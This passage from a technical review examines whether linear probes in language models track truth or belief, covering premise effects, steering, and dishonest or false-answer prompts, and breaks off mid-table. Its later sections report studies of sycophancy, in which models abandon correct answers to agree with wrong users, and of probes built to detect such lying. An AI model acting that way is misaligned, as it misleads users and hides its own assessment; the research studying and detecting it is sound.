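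In the invented example, the probe that takes the premise as asserted has an $E_3$ of 0 and an $E_4$ of 1.67. The probe that weighs the premise has an $E_3$ of 1 and an $E_4$ of 0. The probe that reacts to everything scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 on the four errors.

No probe can score zero on both $E_3$ and $E_4$. Let $r$ be the effect of the denied premise divided by the effect of the affirmed one. Then

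$$E_3 = \max\{r, 0\}, \qquad E_4 = |r - 1|$$

$E_3$ is zero only if $r$ is zero or negative, and $E_4$ only if $r$ is 1. Their sum is exactly 1 when $r$ lies between 0 and 1, and larger otherwise. The sum alone does not measure quality, because it can exceed 1 whether or not something is wrong. If $r$ is above 1, a denied premise supports the hypothesis more than an affirmed one, which is wrong for both kinds of belief. If $r$ is negative, nothing is wrong, because a conditional belief may well fall when the prompt denies a supporting premise.

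### Science questions and unseen pictures

Schouten and colleagues took claims that a model may already know from EntailmentBank, a set of grade-school science questions with the facts that support each answer. A prompt contains a question with two options, followed by the supporting facts, each labeled "is correct" or "is incorrect", and ends with a claim that one option is correct or incorrect. The supporting facts imply the right option and contradict the wrong one.

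The claims that a model cannot know come from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs written about pictures, which the model never sees. The prompt says that a description such as "Four children are playing in some water" is correct or incorrect for picture A, then makes a claim about the same picture, such as "The children are wet." An unrelated premise describes a second picture, B.

They probed Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B before and after instruction tuning. The probes read the full stop after the final "correct" or "incorrect". Besides logistic regression, difference of means and CCS, they introduced contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), which also needs no labels. CCR looks for a direction $\theta$ of length 1 such that the activations for a claim and its negation are mirror images:

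$$\min_\theta \; \lVert x^+ - (I - 2\theta\theta^\top)\,x^- \rVert^2$$

After 1,000 training steps, 30 CCR probes with different starting points had the same accuracy, while the CCS probes still varied.

Each probe has two versions, one fitted on hypotheses alone and one fitted on hypotheses after affirmed premises. The first version is applied to prompts with premises without refitting, which is how someone would normally use a probe fitted on plain statements. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B at each probe's most accurate layer. Accuracy is for prompts with affirmed premises, and "model's answer" compares the probabilities the model gives to "correct" and "incorrect".

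| Data | Probe | Fitted with premises | Layer | Accuracy | $E_1$, scrambled | $E_2$, unrelated | $E_3$ | $E_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Model's answer | – | – | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| Science | Logistic regression | no | 16 | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Science | Logistic regression | yes | 18 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Science | Difference of means | no | 19 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
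| Science | Difference of means | yes | 14 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Science | CCR | no | 14 | 0.63 | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Science | CCR | yes | 16 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 1.27 |
| Pictures | Model's answer | – | – | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 1.35 |
| Pictures | Logistic regression | no | 13 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| Pictures | Logistic regression | yes | 16 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
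| Pictures | Difference of means | no | 13 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| Pictures | Difference of means | yes | 17 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Pictures | CCR | no | 7 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Pictures | CCR | yes | 26 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

### Gibberish can matter as much as a premise

An $E_1$ near 1 means that a premise of random letters moved the score about as far as the real premise did. Most of the probes fitted without premises had an $E_1$ near 1, and the errors were larger for Llama-2-13B. On the science questions, its frozen probes had an $E_1$ between 1.48 and 1.80 at their most accurate layers.

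Because the errors are ratios, the same value can reflect shifts of very different sizes. After affirmed premises, the frozen CCR probe for the 7B model gave implied answers an average of only 0.55, against an overall average of 0.49 without premises, so an error of 1 is a small shift. The frozen logistic probe gave them 0.78, against 0.50, so a similar error is more serious. The $E_2$ errors on the science questions are partly excusable, because the "unrelated" premises there are facts that the dataset's builders had ranked as potentially relevant and then left out, so some of them may bear on the answer. This doesn't apply to gibberish premises, although the text around them still includes "is correct" or "is incorrect".

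The model's own answers had errors of 0.88 to 0.96, so the errors don't come only from the probes. But fitting the probes with premises roughly halved both errors for most of them. The activations must therefore have contained information that separates relevant from irrelevant text better than the frozen probes or the model's answers did.

Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe classified claims better than chance while ignoring the premises. They conclude that the models don't represent prior beliefs fully independently of context. So even a probe fitted on isolated statements may read beliefs that the prompt can affect.

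### A denied premise works differently in the two datasets

On the science questions, probes fitted with premises behaved roughly like conditional beliefs, with $E_3$ close to zero. Their $E_4$ scores of 1.16 to 1.27 correspond to an $r$ of about −0.2, so calling the supporting facts incorrect removed their effect and pushed the probe's score slightly the other way. This is reasonable because denying a reason for an answer doesn't usually show that the answer is wrong.

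On the pictures, $E_3$ and $E_4$ sum to between 1.03 and 1.07 for the same kinds of probe, and $r$ is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. A description labelled incorrect moved the score in the same direction as one labelled correct, and more than half as far in most cases. The model has never seen the pictures, so it can hardly be relying on its own knowledge of them. A simpler explanation is that any mention of children playing in water makes "The children are wet" fit the text better. Some of the shift may be legitimate, because a description that gets the number of children wrong can still be right that they are in water.

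The logistic probe fitted on picture claims alone gave implied claims an average score of 0.67 after a correct description and 0.75 after an incorrect one. No kind of belief would justify the higher score after an incorrect description. In SNLI, the wording of a claim is often enough to predict its label without the description. Schouten and colleagues think the probe picked up some of these wording patterns, though its response to premises suggests that it also picked up something else.

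The errors also depend on the layer. Between layers 16 and 26 of Llama-2-7B, the accuracy of the logistic probe fitted with picture descriptions stayed at 95%, but $E_3$ fell from 0.63 to 0.44 and $E_4$ rose from 0.42 to 0.61. Whether the prompt called the description correct therefore had more influence in the later layer. Instruction tuning had a similar effect in OLMo-7B. In the tuned model's later layers, the errors of probes fitted without premises shifted towards $E_4$, so these probes depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. If so, probe results from base models may understate how closely scores follow the prompt in a chat model.

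### Moving a premise along the truth direction

These scores show that premises and hypotheses are related along the truth direction, but not that the model uses this direction to infer one from the other. To test this, Schouten and colleagues changed the activations of the premises in Llama-2-13B without changing the text. They subtracted a probe's direction in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, and then used the same direction to score the hypothesis that followed.

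The intervention lowered the probability of hypotheses implied by the premises and raised the probability of hypotheses they contradicted. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points. Writing "incorrect" in the prompt lowered the average for implied answers by 25 to 28 points at the layers where the CCR and difference-of-means probes worked well. The intervention's largest effect was therefore a little over a third of the effect of a written denial.

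The subtracted directions all had the same length, but the logistic regression direction had a smaller effect than the other two. This makes it less likely that any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. The opposite movements for implied and contradicted hypotheses are stronger evidence, since general damage to the activations would be unlikely to produce them. The results support the claim that the model uses something along these directions when it draws inferences from earlier text. But the premises in the fitting data were both true and affirmed, so the directions could still encode whether the prompt presents a sentence as correct rather than whether the model believes it.

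### Passages that contain the answer

When a prompt supplies a passage and asks a question about it, the right answer is the one in the passage, even if the passage is false. Bao and colleagues distinguish this contextual truthfulness from factual truthfulness, and tested whether probes fitted only on simple facts would also detect it. They took four probes fitted on Llama-3.1-8B and, without refitting them, applied them to two question-answering sets with passages, SciQ and BoolQ, and to news summaries from XSum. In SciQ, each probe had to distinguish the right option from a random wrong one for 1,000 science questions.

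The probes transferred to all three tasks and generally did better when the prompt also listed the answer options or gave worked examples. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that a direction learned from facts also tracks whether a claim is true according to a passage.

The question-answering results only weakly support that conclusion, because they include no reported test with falsified passages. An accurate science passage gives the true answer, which the model may already have learned in training. The news summaries are a better test, because the model is less likely to have learned a particular article's contents. However, the accurate summaries came from one collection and the inaccurate ones from another, so a probe might also have used differences in style.

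A cleaner test would change a passage so that it gives a wrong answer, then ask two versions of the question, one about what the passage says and one about what is true. For each version, it would compare the probe's scores for the passage's answer and the true one. A probe that gave the passage's answer a high score in both versions would be following what the passage asserts. A probe that gave it a high score only when the question was about what the passage says would be tracking whether the answer is correct for the question asked.

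Bao and colleagues did include false text in another test, which used multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They put five worked examples before each question, either all with correct answers or with wrong answers in the last three. The two kinds of prompt had nearly the same effect on the probes. They measured both AUROC, which can stay the same when all the scores shift, and the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probe's probability and the correct label, which such a shift would normally change. The probes read layer 12 of 32, which may be too early for false demonstrations to have much effect. Three wrong examples out of five are also a much weaker pattern than forty with consistently swapped labels.

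### How a passage turns and stretches the direction

A frozen probe can fail on a prompt with a passage because the model's representation of truth has changed, or only because it now lies along a different direction. Adarsh and colleagues measured such changes directly. For each statement, they instructed a model to write text supporting it and text refuting it, both with and without a relevant passage. At the last token of the prompt, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the one for the true response. This gives a truth vector without the passage, $v_{nc}$, and one with it, $v_c$. They compared the angle between the two vectors and their relative magnitude:

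$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_c^\top v_{nc}}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_{nc}\rVert}, \qquad \frac{\lVert v_c\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{nc}\rVert^2}$$

Relevant passages usually lengthened the vector in the middle layers. At the final layer, the average ratio of squared lengths for Llama-3.1-8B was still significantly above 1 on seven of eight datasets. The highest was 1.34, meaning a vector about 16% longer, for passages that agreed with what the model had learned in training. Mistral-Nemo-12B had ratios between 0.85 and 1.18, so the lengthening isn't universal.

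Adarsh and colleagues tested whether a passage's content matters by replacing the passage with random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense sentences, random Wikipedia paragraphs, or passages meant for other statements. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the truth vector 13 to 22 degrees further than these replacements did. Passages that agreed with its knowledge turned it 7 to 10 degrees less than nonsense sentences, Wikipedia paragraphs and passages meant for other statements. In the two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, relevant passages differed from random ones mainly in how much they lengthened the vector. The effect of dense legal text often did not differ measurably from that of random text.

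Part of this turning comes from having more text in the prompt, because even gibberish changes the angle. If a passage turned the truth vector by 60 degrees without changing the vector's length, the gap between a frozen difference-of-means probe's raw scores for true and false responses would halve.

But it is doubtful that these angles concern truth. A true statement's truth vector is the activation for "support" minus the activation for "refute", and for a false statement the subtraction is reversed. Swapping a statement's "true" and "false" labels would therefore reverse both of its vectors without changing the angle between them or the ratio of their lengths. The measurements would be the same even if every truth label in the data were wrong. They directly describe how a passage changes the difference between being told to support a statement and being told to refute it, which is a difference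 in the prescribed answer. Adarsh and colleagues also report that steering along these vectors flips the model's output, but steering along a support-or-refute direction could do the same.

Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the direction a probe learns and how well that direction transfers to other tasks.

### When a change in score is a fault

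A probe meant to detect truth should give a claim the same score when irrelevant text is added before it. A probe meant to detect the model's belief is harder to judge, because irrelevant text may distract the model. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues (2024) of questions that models answered correctly without added text. When a passage was added, relevant or not, six models stopped giving the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases. In such cases, a stable probe score could mean either that the model still represents the right answer or that the probe has missed a real change.

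If gibberish before the claim changes the probe's score but not the model's answers, even when the model is asked in several ways, the probe is more likely at fault. Schouten and colleagues argue that using several probing methods makes it less likely that their results come from a flaw in one of them. But all their probes are linear and learned from the same prompts, so they could still share a weakness. They conclude that the limited coherence they found makes it inaccurate to describe current probe scores as a model's beliefs.

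If a model weighed relevant but false earlier text against its own beliefs, it should resist that text most on the facts it is most certain of. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* finds little sign of this in its simplest setting, where the model gets a single passage and no reminder of what it knows. Four of five models followed the passage 94% to 99% of the time on the facts they were most certain of, and 97% to 100% of the time on those they were least certain of.

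A model can follow a text without believing it. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned structured data into sentences, and some of the data contradicted known facts. The false data lowered the sentences' average faithfulness to the data by only 0.049 on a five-point scale, according to the automatic judge that the researchers considered more reliable. A model that accurately reports false data has done the task correctly, and a probe that scores the resulting sentence as false could be right about both the world and the model's belief.

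Proper updating also has to be selective. Under the premise that Paris is in Italy, the Eiffel Tower should be in Italy too, but Lyon should still be in France. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) finds that models often fail at this, either by ignoring the premise or by relying on it too much. A probe test could include both kinds of claim. If the scores for the Eiffel Tower and Lyon moved together, the probe would be reacting to the presence of a false premise rather than to its consequences, much as the truth co-occurrence hypothesis of Ravfogel and colleagues would predict.

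### Beliefs that survive other beliefs

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, treat sensitivity to other statements as a property of the model worth measuring. They fitted probes that sort statements into true, false and neither, and applied them to 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They paired each statement $P$ that a probe classified as true with every other statement $x$ that the probe did not classify as false, and probed the sentence "Given $x$, $P$." The stability of $P$ is the share of these pairs in which its score stays above a threshold, set at the lowest score of any statement classified as true on its own.

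Typical stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medicine uses. A statement's score alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, among statements with similar scores, the less stable ones moved more when a user repeatedly challenged the model. This gives the stability measure some behavioural support, which most probe results lack.

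But a belief can have low stability even when the added statements give no good reason to doubt it. Most pairs of city statements presumably concern different cities, and the location of Oslo has no bearing on the location of Paris. Schouten and colleagues would count a drop in score after such a statement as an $E_2$ error. Dies and colleagues also use a definition under which "Given $x$, $P$" is neither true nor false whenever $x$ is false. If the scores are coherent, the probability that the whole sentence is true can then never exceed the probability that $P$ is true. A supporting premise cannot raise the score, and a doubtful one lowers it even if the model is certain of $P$. So the measure mixes doubt about the claim with doubt about the premise, which $E_3$ and $E_4$ were meant to separate.

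## Users who state a wrong answer, and users who expect a false one

A model can process a false premise without endorsing it, but it may adopt a user's wrong answer as its own reply. This tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes that work on plain statements can tell when a model has given up its own answer to agree with a user. It also tests the probes on statements that follow a request for dishonesty, where the user expects a falsehood.

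### Pairs in which the model agrees both times

Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice questions from the science and technology subjects in MMLU and recorded its answers as its "true belief". They then asked the same questions after a short biography in which a user, such as a physics professor at Stanford, states an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. They matched each lie with an honest case that has the same question and biography.

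They describe the honest cases as ones where the model "remains steadfast", which sounds as if it resisted the user. But in their worked example, the user in the honest case simply states the answer that the model had already given:

| | Sycophantic case | Honest case |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first answer, with no user opinion | A | A |
| User's stated answer | D | A |
| Model's final answer | D | A |
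| Model agrees with the user | yes | yes |
| Model keeps its first answer | no | yes |

A probe therefore can't use agreement, the question or the biography to separate the two cases. A probe that scored whatever the user asserts, or whatever the model outputs, as true would score both cases alike and get an AUROC of about 0.5. A probe that tracked truth should get close to 1 whenever the first answer was correct.

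A high score would not prove that a probe tracks truth, because the model's first answer is also the more probable reply to the bare question. A low score is ambiguous too, because the model may have changed its mind. Llama-3.3-70B switched to the user's answer only 8.5% of the time, but it did so more often when it had been unsure or wrong, and deferring to a professor when unsure isn't lying. To reduce this problem, Ying and colleagues kept only questions where the model gave its first answer a probability above 0.5 or, in a second version, where that answer was correct. The results were similar, but neither filter shows that the model still held its first answer after reading the professor's opinion.

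### True statements that break the request

For the second set, Ying and colleagues placed true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." A user who gives this prompt expects false statements. The researchers call this set expectation-inverted and label its true statements as lies because they violate the request.

The word "lie" fits poorly here because the model did not choose any of the statements. The label marks whether a statement is the prescribed answer, and in this set every prescribed answer is false and every other statement is true. A frozen probe would have an AUROC of 0 against these labels if it tracked literal truth and 1 if it tracked the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on this set alone could have learned to track either one.

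### Transfer between kinds of truth

The ordinary statements were definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical judgements. The probes were logistic regressions on layer-33 activations, averaged over the assistant's reply. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 because it gave the best transfer among these five kinds of statement.

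| Fitted on | Tested on | AUROC in Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | The same set, held-out items | above 0.95 |
| Definitions | Empirical facts | 0.99 |
| Ordinary statements | Sycophancy | about 0.55 |
| Ordinary statements | Expectation-inverted | about 0.55 |
| Sycophancy | Definitions | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted | Ordinary statements | about 0.28 |
| All sets together | Each set | close to the best single-set probe |

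The 0.55 on sycophancy is roughly what a probe would get if it followed the user's answer or the model's output. The format could also explain the low score. The replies take the form "I believe the best answer is (D)", so the two replies in a pair differ by a single letter, and averaging over the whole reply dilutes that difference. However, probes fitted on the base model, before chat training, did considerably better on this task, so the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

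On the expectation-inverted set, the probes scored 0.55, far from both 0 and 1, so they followed neither literal truth nor the request. The reverse test is more informative, because its AUROC of 0.28 becomes 0.72 if we fit the probe with truth labels instead of honesty labels. The direction that separates true from false statements after the dishonest prompt therefore still ranks ordinary statements by truth fairly well.

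### Base models and chat models

Ying and colleagues repeated the sycophancy test on base models, using stronger regularisation and leaving out the ethical statements. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes fitted on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the scores were 0.74 and 0.59. Probes also scored higher in the base model than in the chat model for two pairs of Qwen models, but only with the stronger regularisation.

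They conclude that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and they suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The measurements support the first claim better than the second, because base models can be very sycophantic without any such shift. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including the base models OPT and Pythia, on MMLU questions for which the user stated a wrong answer. Every model agreed with the user at least 46.6% of the time.

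### When two probes point the same way

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It explained only 56% of the variation in transfer. They got 98% with a version that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

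Here $w_A$ is the probe being transferred, $w_B$ is the probe fitted for the test set, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This quantity is called the Mahalanobis cosine. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, with variances 100 and 1, and the probes are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their ordinary cosine is 0, but their Mahalanobis cosine is $(100-1)/(100+1) = 0.98$. The probes agree in practice because they differ only on a coordinate that hardly varies.

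Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of the 98% to future work, but the formula already explains much of it. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test items, so the expression is the correlation between those scores. Probe $B$ classifies its own set almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate with $B$'s will also classify that set well. The Mahalanobis cosine compares probes better than the ordinary cosine does, but its success reveals little about how the model represents truth.

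### What a jointly fitted probe has found

One probe fitted on all the sets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists and that the probes fitted on a single set failed to find it. They propose that the model has truth directions at every level of generality.

The labels make "truth" the wrong name for that direction. The joint probe has to score true statements above false ones after an ordinary prompt, and false ones above true ones after the dishonest prompt. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let $r$ be +1 for an ordinary prompt and −1 for the dishonest one, and suppose that within each set

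$$x \approx \mu_r + \tau\,g + \tau r\,e$$

where $g$ carries truth regardless of the prompt and $e$ carries whether the statement suits the request. A probe $w$ ranks both sets by the honesty label only if $w^\top(g+e)$ and $w^\top(e-g)$ are both positive, which means

$$w^\top e > |w^\top g|$$

So a probe that succeeds on both sets must give more weight to whether the statement suits the request than to whether it is true. Such a probe does not detect literal truth, but it may still be useful for detecting dishonesty, if dishonesty means departing from what the user expects.

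Even without the dishonest prompts, a probe's success on the sets it was jointly fitted to is weak evidence that they share one signal. The activations have 8,192 coordinates, and a probe can combine a separate cue for each set. Ying and colleagues found one direction that worked on every set, removed it from the activations, and fitted another. Repeating this gave them five mutually perpendicular directions, each with high accuracy across the sets. If so many directions separate the labels, finding one of them doesn't show that the model has a single general representation of truth.

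Steering gives a further reason for doubt. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues derived one general direction and 14 set-specific ones from the ordinary, sycophancy and earlier factual sets, leaving out the expectation-inverted set. They added each direction to the model's activations at layer 15 while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in

$$\log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q)$$

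where $a^+$ is the right answer to question $q$ and $a^-$ is a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The set-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In other words, the odds of the right answer went up by about 5% or down by about 7%. These are small effects, and Ying and colleagues report no random direction for comparison. Still, a direction that represented truth and that the model used should not favour wrong answers. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. This would make sense if the general direction were partly a sum of narrower directions, which is one of the explanations that Ying and colleagues offer.

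### Nearly perpendicular directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested this sum explanation more directly. They had three models with up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven sets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another model graded the answers, and the probes had to predict which were correct.

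In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine below 0.5. Probes transferred among sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer elsewhere. A probe fitted on all seven sets together did about as well as one made by adding up the weights of the seven separate probes. If the projection onto each probe's direction is nearly constant on the other tasks' data, adding the directions reduces accuracy only slightly, and the combined probe works on every task in the sum without capturing anything the tasks share.

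Leaving a task out of the fit helps test whether a probe has found one shared signal or several separate ones. When Azizian and colleagues fitted a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, its AUROC dropped substantially whichever task they left out. The best weighted combination of the six other directions also fell short, even when they used the seventh task's own labels to choose the weights. A more complex probe with 16 small networks did no better than the linear one. Ying and colleagues report a high score for their joint probe, but they cross-validated it within sets that were all in the fit, so the score doesn't rule out several separate signals.

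But the two papers measure different things. Azizian and colleagues use answers that the model got wrong as negative examples. The model often didn't know these answers were wrong, so the probes may learn signs of uncertainty instead of falsity, and these signs could well differ between arithmetic and biology. Ying and colleagues' ordinary statements are well-known facts and obvious falsehoods, and probes transferred between kinds of these statements without joint fitting. There is good evidence that several kinds of simple statements share a signal, but not that this signal extends to a model's own answers under pressure.

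Ying and colleagues tested how the kinds of truth overlap by erasing everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind, then fitting new probes on the other kinds. The new probes still worked perfectly on the kinds they were fitted on, but they transferred to some kinds and failed on others. This pattern would not appear if all kinds shared one universal direction, or if each kind had a separate direction.

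### Does the model still register the error?

If a truth probe scores a sycophantic answer no lower than an honest one, the model may have stopped representing the answer as false. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that it still does. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. Pandey measured how much each attention head's average output at the end of the prompt changes when the user is wrong instead of right:

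$$w_h = \big\lVert W_O^{h}\,(\bar v_h^{+} - \bar v_h^{-})\big\rVert$$

The vectors $\bar v_h^+$ and $\bar v_h^-$ are the head's averages for wrong and right users, and $W_O^h$ converts them into what the head adds to the residual stream. A second ranking used plain true and false statements. The two lists of top heads overlapped by 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging plain statements only moved from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference, not knowledge. The effect was reversed in Qwen3-8B, where zeroing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. That model's accuracy on plain statements was 50% both before and after. If half the statements were true, that is chance level, so the model had little accuracy to lose.

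The head rankings also don't show that a model detects the error when it agrees with a wrong user. They compare wrong users with right ones, regardless of how the model responds. Gemma-2-2B corrected most of the wrong users, so those corrections could account for much of the difference.

Qwen3-8B provides better evidence, because it agreed with every wrong user in the test. Pandey trained a probe on this model to distinguish wrong users from right ones, then applied it unchanged to plain statements about other facts. The probe separated false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85. The model's activations must therefore carry some information about whether the user is wrong, even though its answers don't show it. But the probe reads a late layer at the end of the prompt, so it could be detecting how likely the model is to say yes.

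Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion using the logit lens. At every layer, they scored an option $x$ by where its logit falls between the lowest and highest of the four options:

$$DS(x) = \frac{\ell_x - \min(\ell_A, \ell_B, \ell_C, \ell_D)}{\max(\ell_A, \ell_B, \ell_C, \ell_D) - \min(\ell_A, \ell_B, \ell_C, \ell_D)}$$

Without a user opinion, Llama-3.1-8B favoured the right answer from about layer 16. With a wrong opinion in the prompt, it never strongly favoured the right answer at any layer, and by about layer 19 it clearly favoured the user's answer. With false demonstrations, by contrast, Halawi and colleagues found that preference for the right answer first rose and then fell. "Overridden" is therefore misleading here, because the lens shows no strong preference for the right answer to begin with.

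Wang and colleagues also replaced activations in Llama's last layer with those from a run without the opinion, which reduced its agreement by 36%. This is weak evidence of where sycophancy arises, since the last layer feeds directly into the output.

Pandey reports a lens result that seems to support overriding, at least in small models. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between trials where the model corrected the user and trials where it agreed was more than twice as large at layer 19 as at the last layer. But a gap between two groups of trials doesn't show that the model favoured the right answer in the trials where it agreed. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap grew until the last layer.

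These results are compatible if a model can represent the user's claim as false without preparing to say so, since a probe can recover information that the logit lens misses. Pandey's probe may have transferred so much better than those of Ying and colleagues because it reads the end of the user's question, while theirs read the model's own reply. A model may well encode "the user is wrong" at the end of the question and nothing comparable in its reply. This explanation is more likely than Pandey's, which is that ordinary probes absorb too much task-specific variation, because the probe behind the 0.85 was itself an ordinary logistic regression on the residual stream.

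Training a model to be less sycophantic doesn't seem to change this signal much. Pandey trained Mistral-7B on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply corrects a mistaken user or agrees with a correct one. The model's agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2%, but the AUROC of the transferred probe only fell from 0.844 to 0.836.

Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, but that "I believe" produced more agreement than "they believe". An opinion from a third person such as Alice may therefore be a milder test than the same opinion from the user.

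### A sycophancy probe is not a truth probe

Many researchers fit probes to detect sycophancy itself. Such a probe can score well on conversations where no answer is true, so it can't be detecting the truth of the user's opinion there. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) had users push back after the assistant had either corrected a false claim or declined to take a side on a matter of opinion. Probes fitted and tested on the opinion conversations distinguished giving in from holding firm with an AUROC of 0.93 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B.

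Probes fitted on the factual conversations scored 0.91 on the opinion conversations in Gemma but only 0.61 in Llama. A factual sycophancy probe in Gemma may therefore respond mostly to the model giving in to the user. In Llama, the probe depends more on something specific to factual disputes, which could be truth or vocabulary.

Steering experiments in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) also separate truthfulness from sycophancy. Gemma-3-4B answered a question, and the user then doubted its answer. Steering along a known "truthful" direction made both its first and second answers more accurate, but the model abandoned correct answers as often as it did without steering. Steering along a sycophancy direction reduced these reversals from 40.7% to 34.4%. The two directions had a mean cosine similarity of −0.22, whereas exact opposites would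 have −1.

Whether a dataset can separate sycophancy from falsity depends on which of four cases it contains:

| User's claim | Model's reply | Truth of the reply | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | agrees | true | no |
| wrong | agrees | false | yes |
| wrong | corrects the user | true | no |
| right | contradicts the user | false | no |

Genadi and colleagues compare the second case with the third, so agreeing with the user and replying falsely always occur together in their comparison. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, add honest agreements, the first case, which make up 29% of their negative examples. They point out that a probe that has learned only to detect agreement will misjudge these. But on a test set with the same mix, that probe would still have an AUROC of $0.71 + 0.29/2 \approx 0.86$, so a score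 that high would not show that a probe had learned anything else.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses only the first two cases, in which a user states a true or false claim and the assistant agrees. Because the assistant always agrees, the probe cannot use agreement to tell the cases apart. But the "sycophancy" label then depends only on whether the claim is false, so a good truth probe would also pass as a sycophancy probe.

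In all three datasets, every sycophantic reply is false and every other reply is true. None includes the fourth case, in which the model wrongly contradicts a user who is right. That reply would be false but not sycophantic, so a truth probe should score it as false and a sycophancy probe should not flag it.

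## Instructions to answer falsely, and long conversations

Ying and colleagues' dishonest-person prompt requires the model to infer that the user wants false statements. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, instead explicitly told the chat model Gemma 3 27B to answer questions with the opposite of the truth. This instruction inverted a probe that had worked on an empty prompt. After they refitted the probe to withstand the instruction, long conversations about machine consciousness and chakras still inverted it, but only on questions about those topics.

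### Scoring both answers to a question

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This makes "Yes" correct as often as "No". They checked the results by hand. The general questions cover basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?" Other sets cover the topic of each conversation.

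They ran every question twice, once with "Yes" as the assistant's answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. The probe therefore also scores answers that the model would not have given. It is a logistic regression fitted on 90% of the general questions. If $\phi(q,a)$ is its raw score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the true and false answers, the margin is

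$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

Here is an example with two questions and invented scores:

| Question | True answer | Empty prompt: true answer, false answer | Difference | After a conversation: true answer, false answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through the vacuum of space? | No | 2.0, −1.0 | 3.0 | −1.5, 0.5 | −2.0 |
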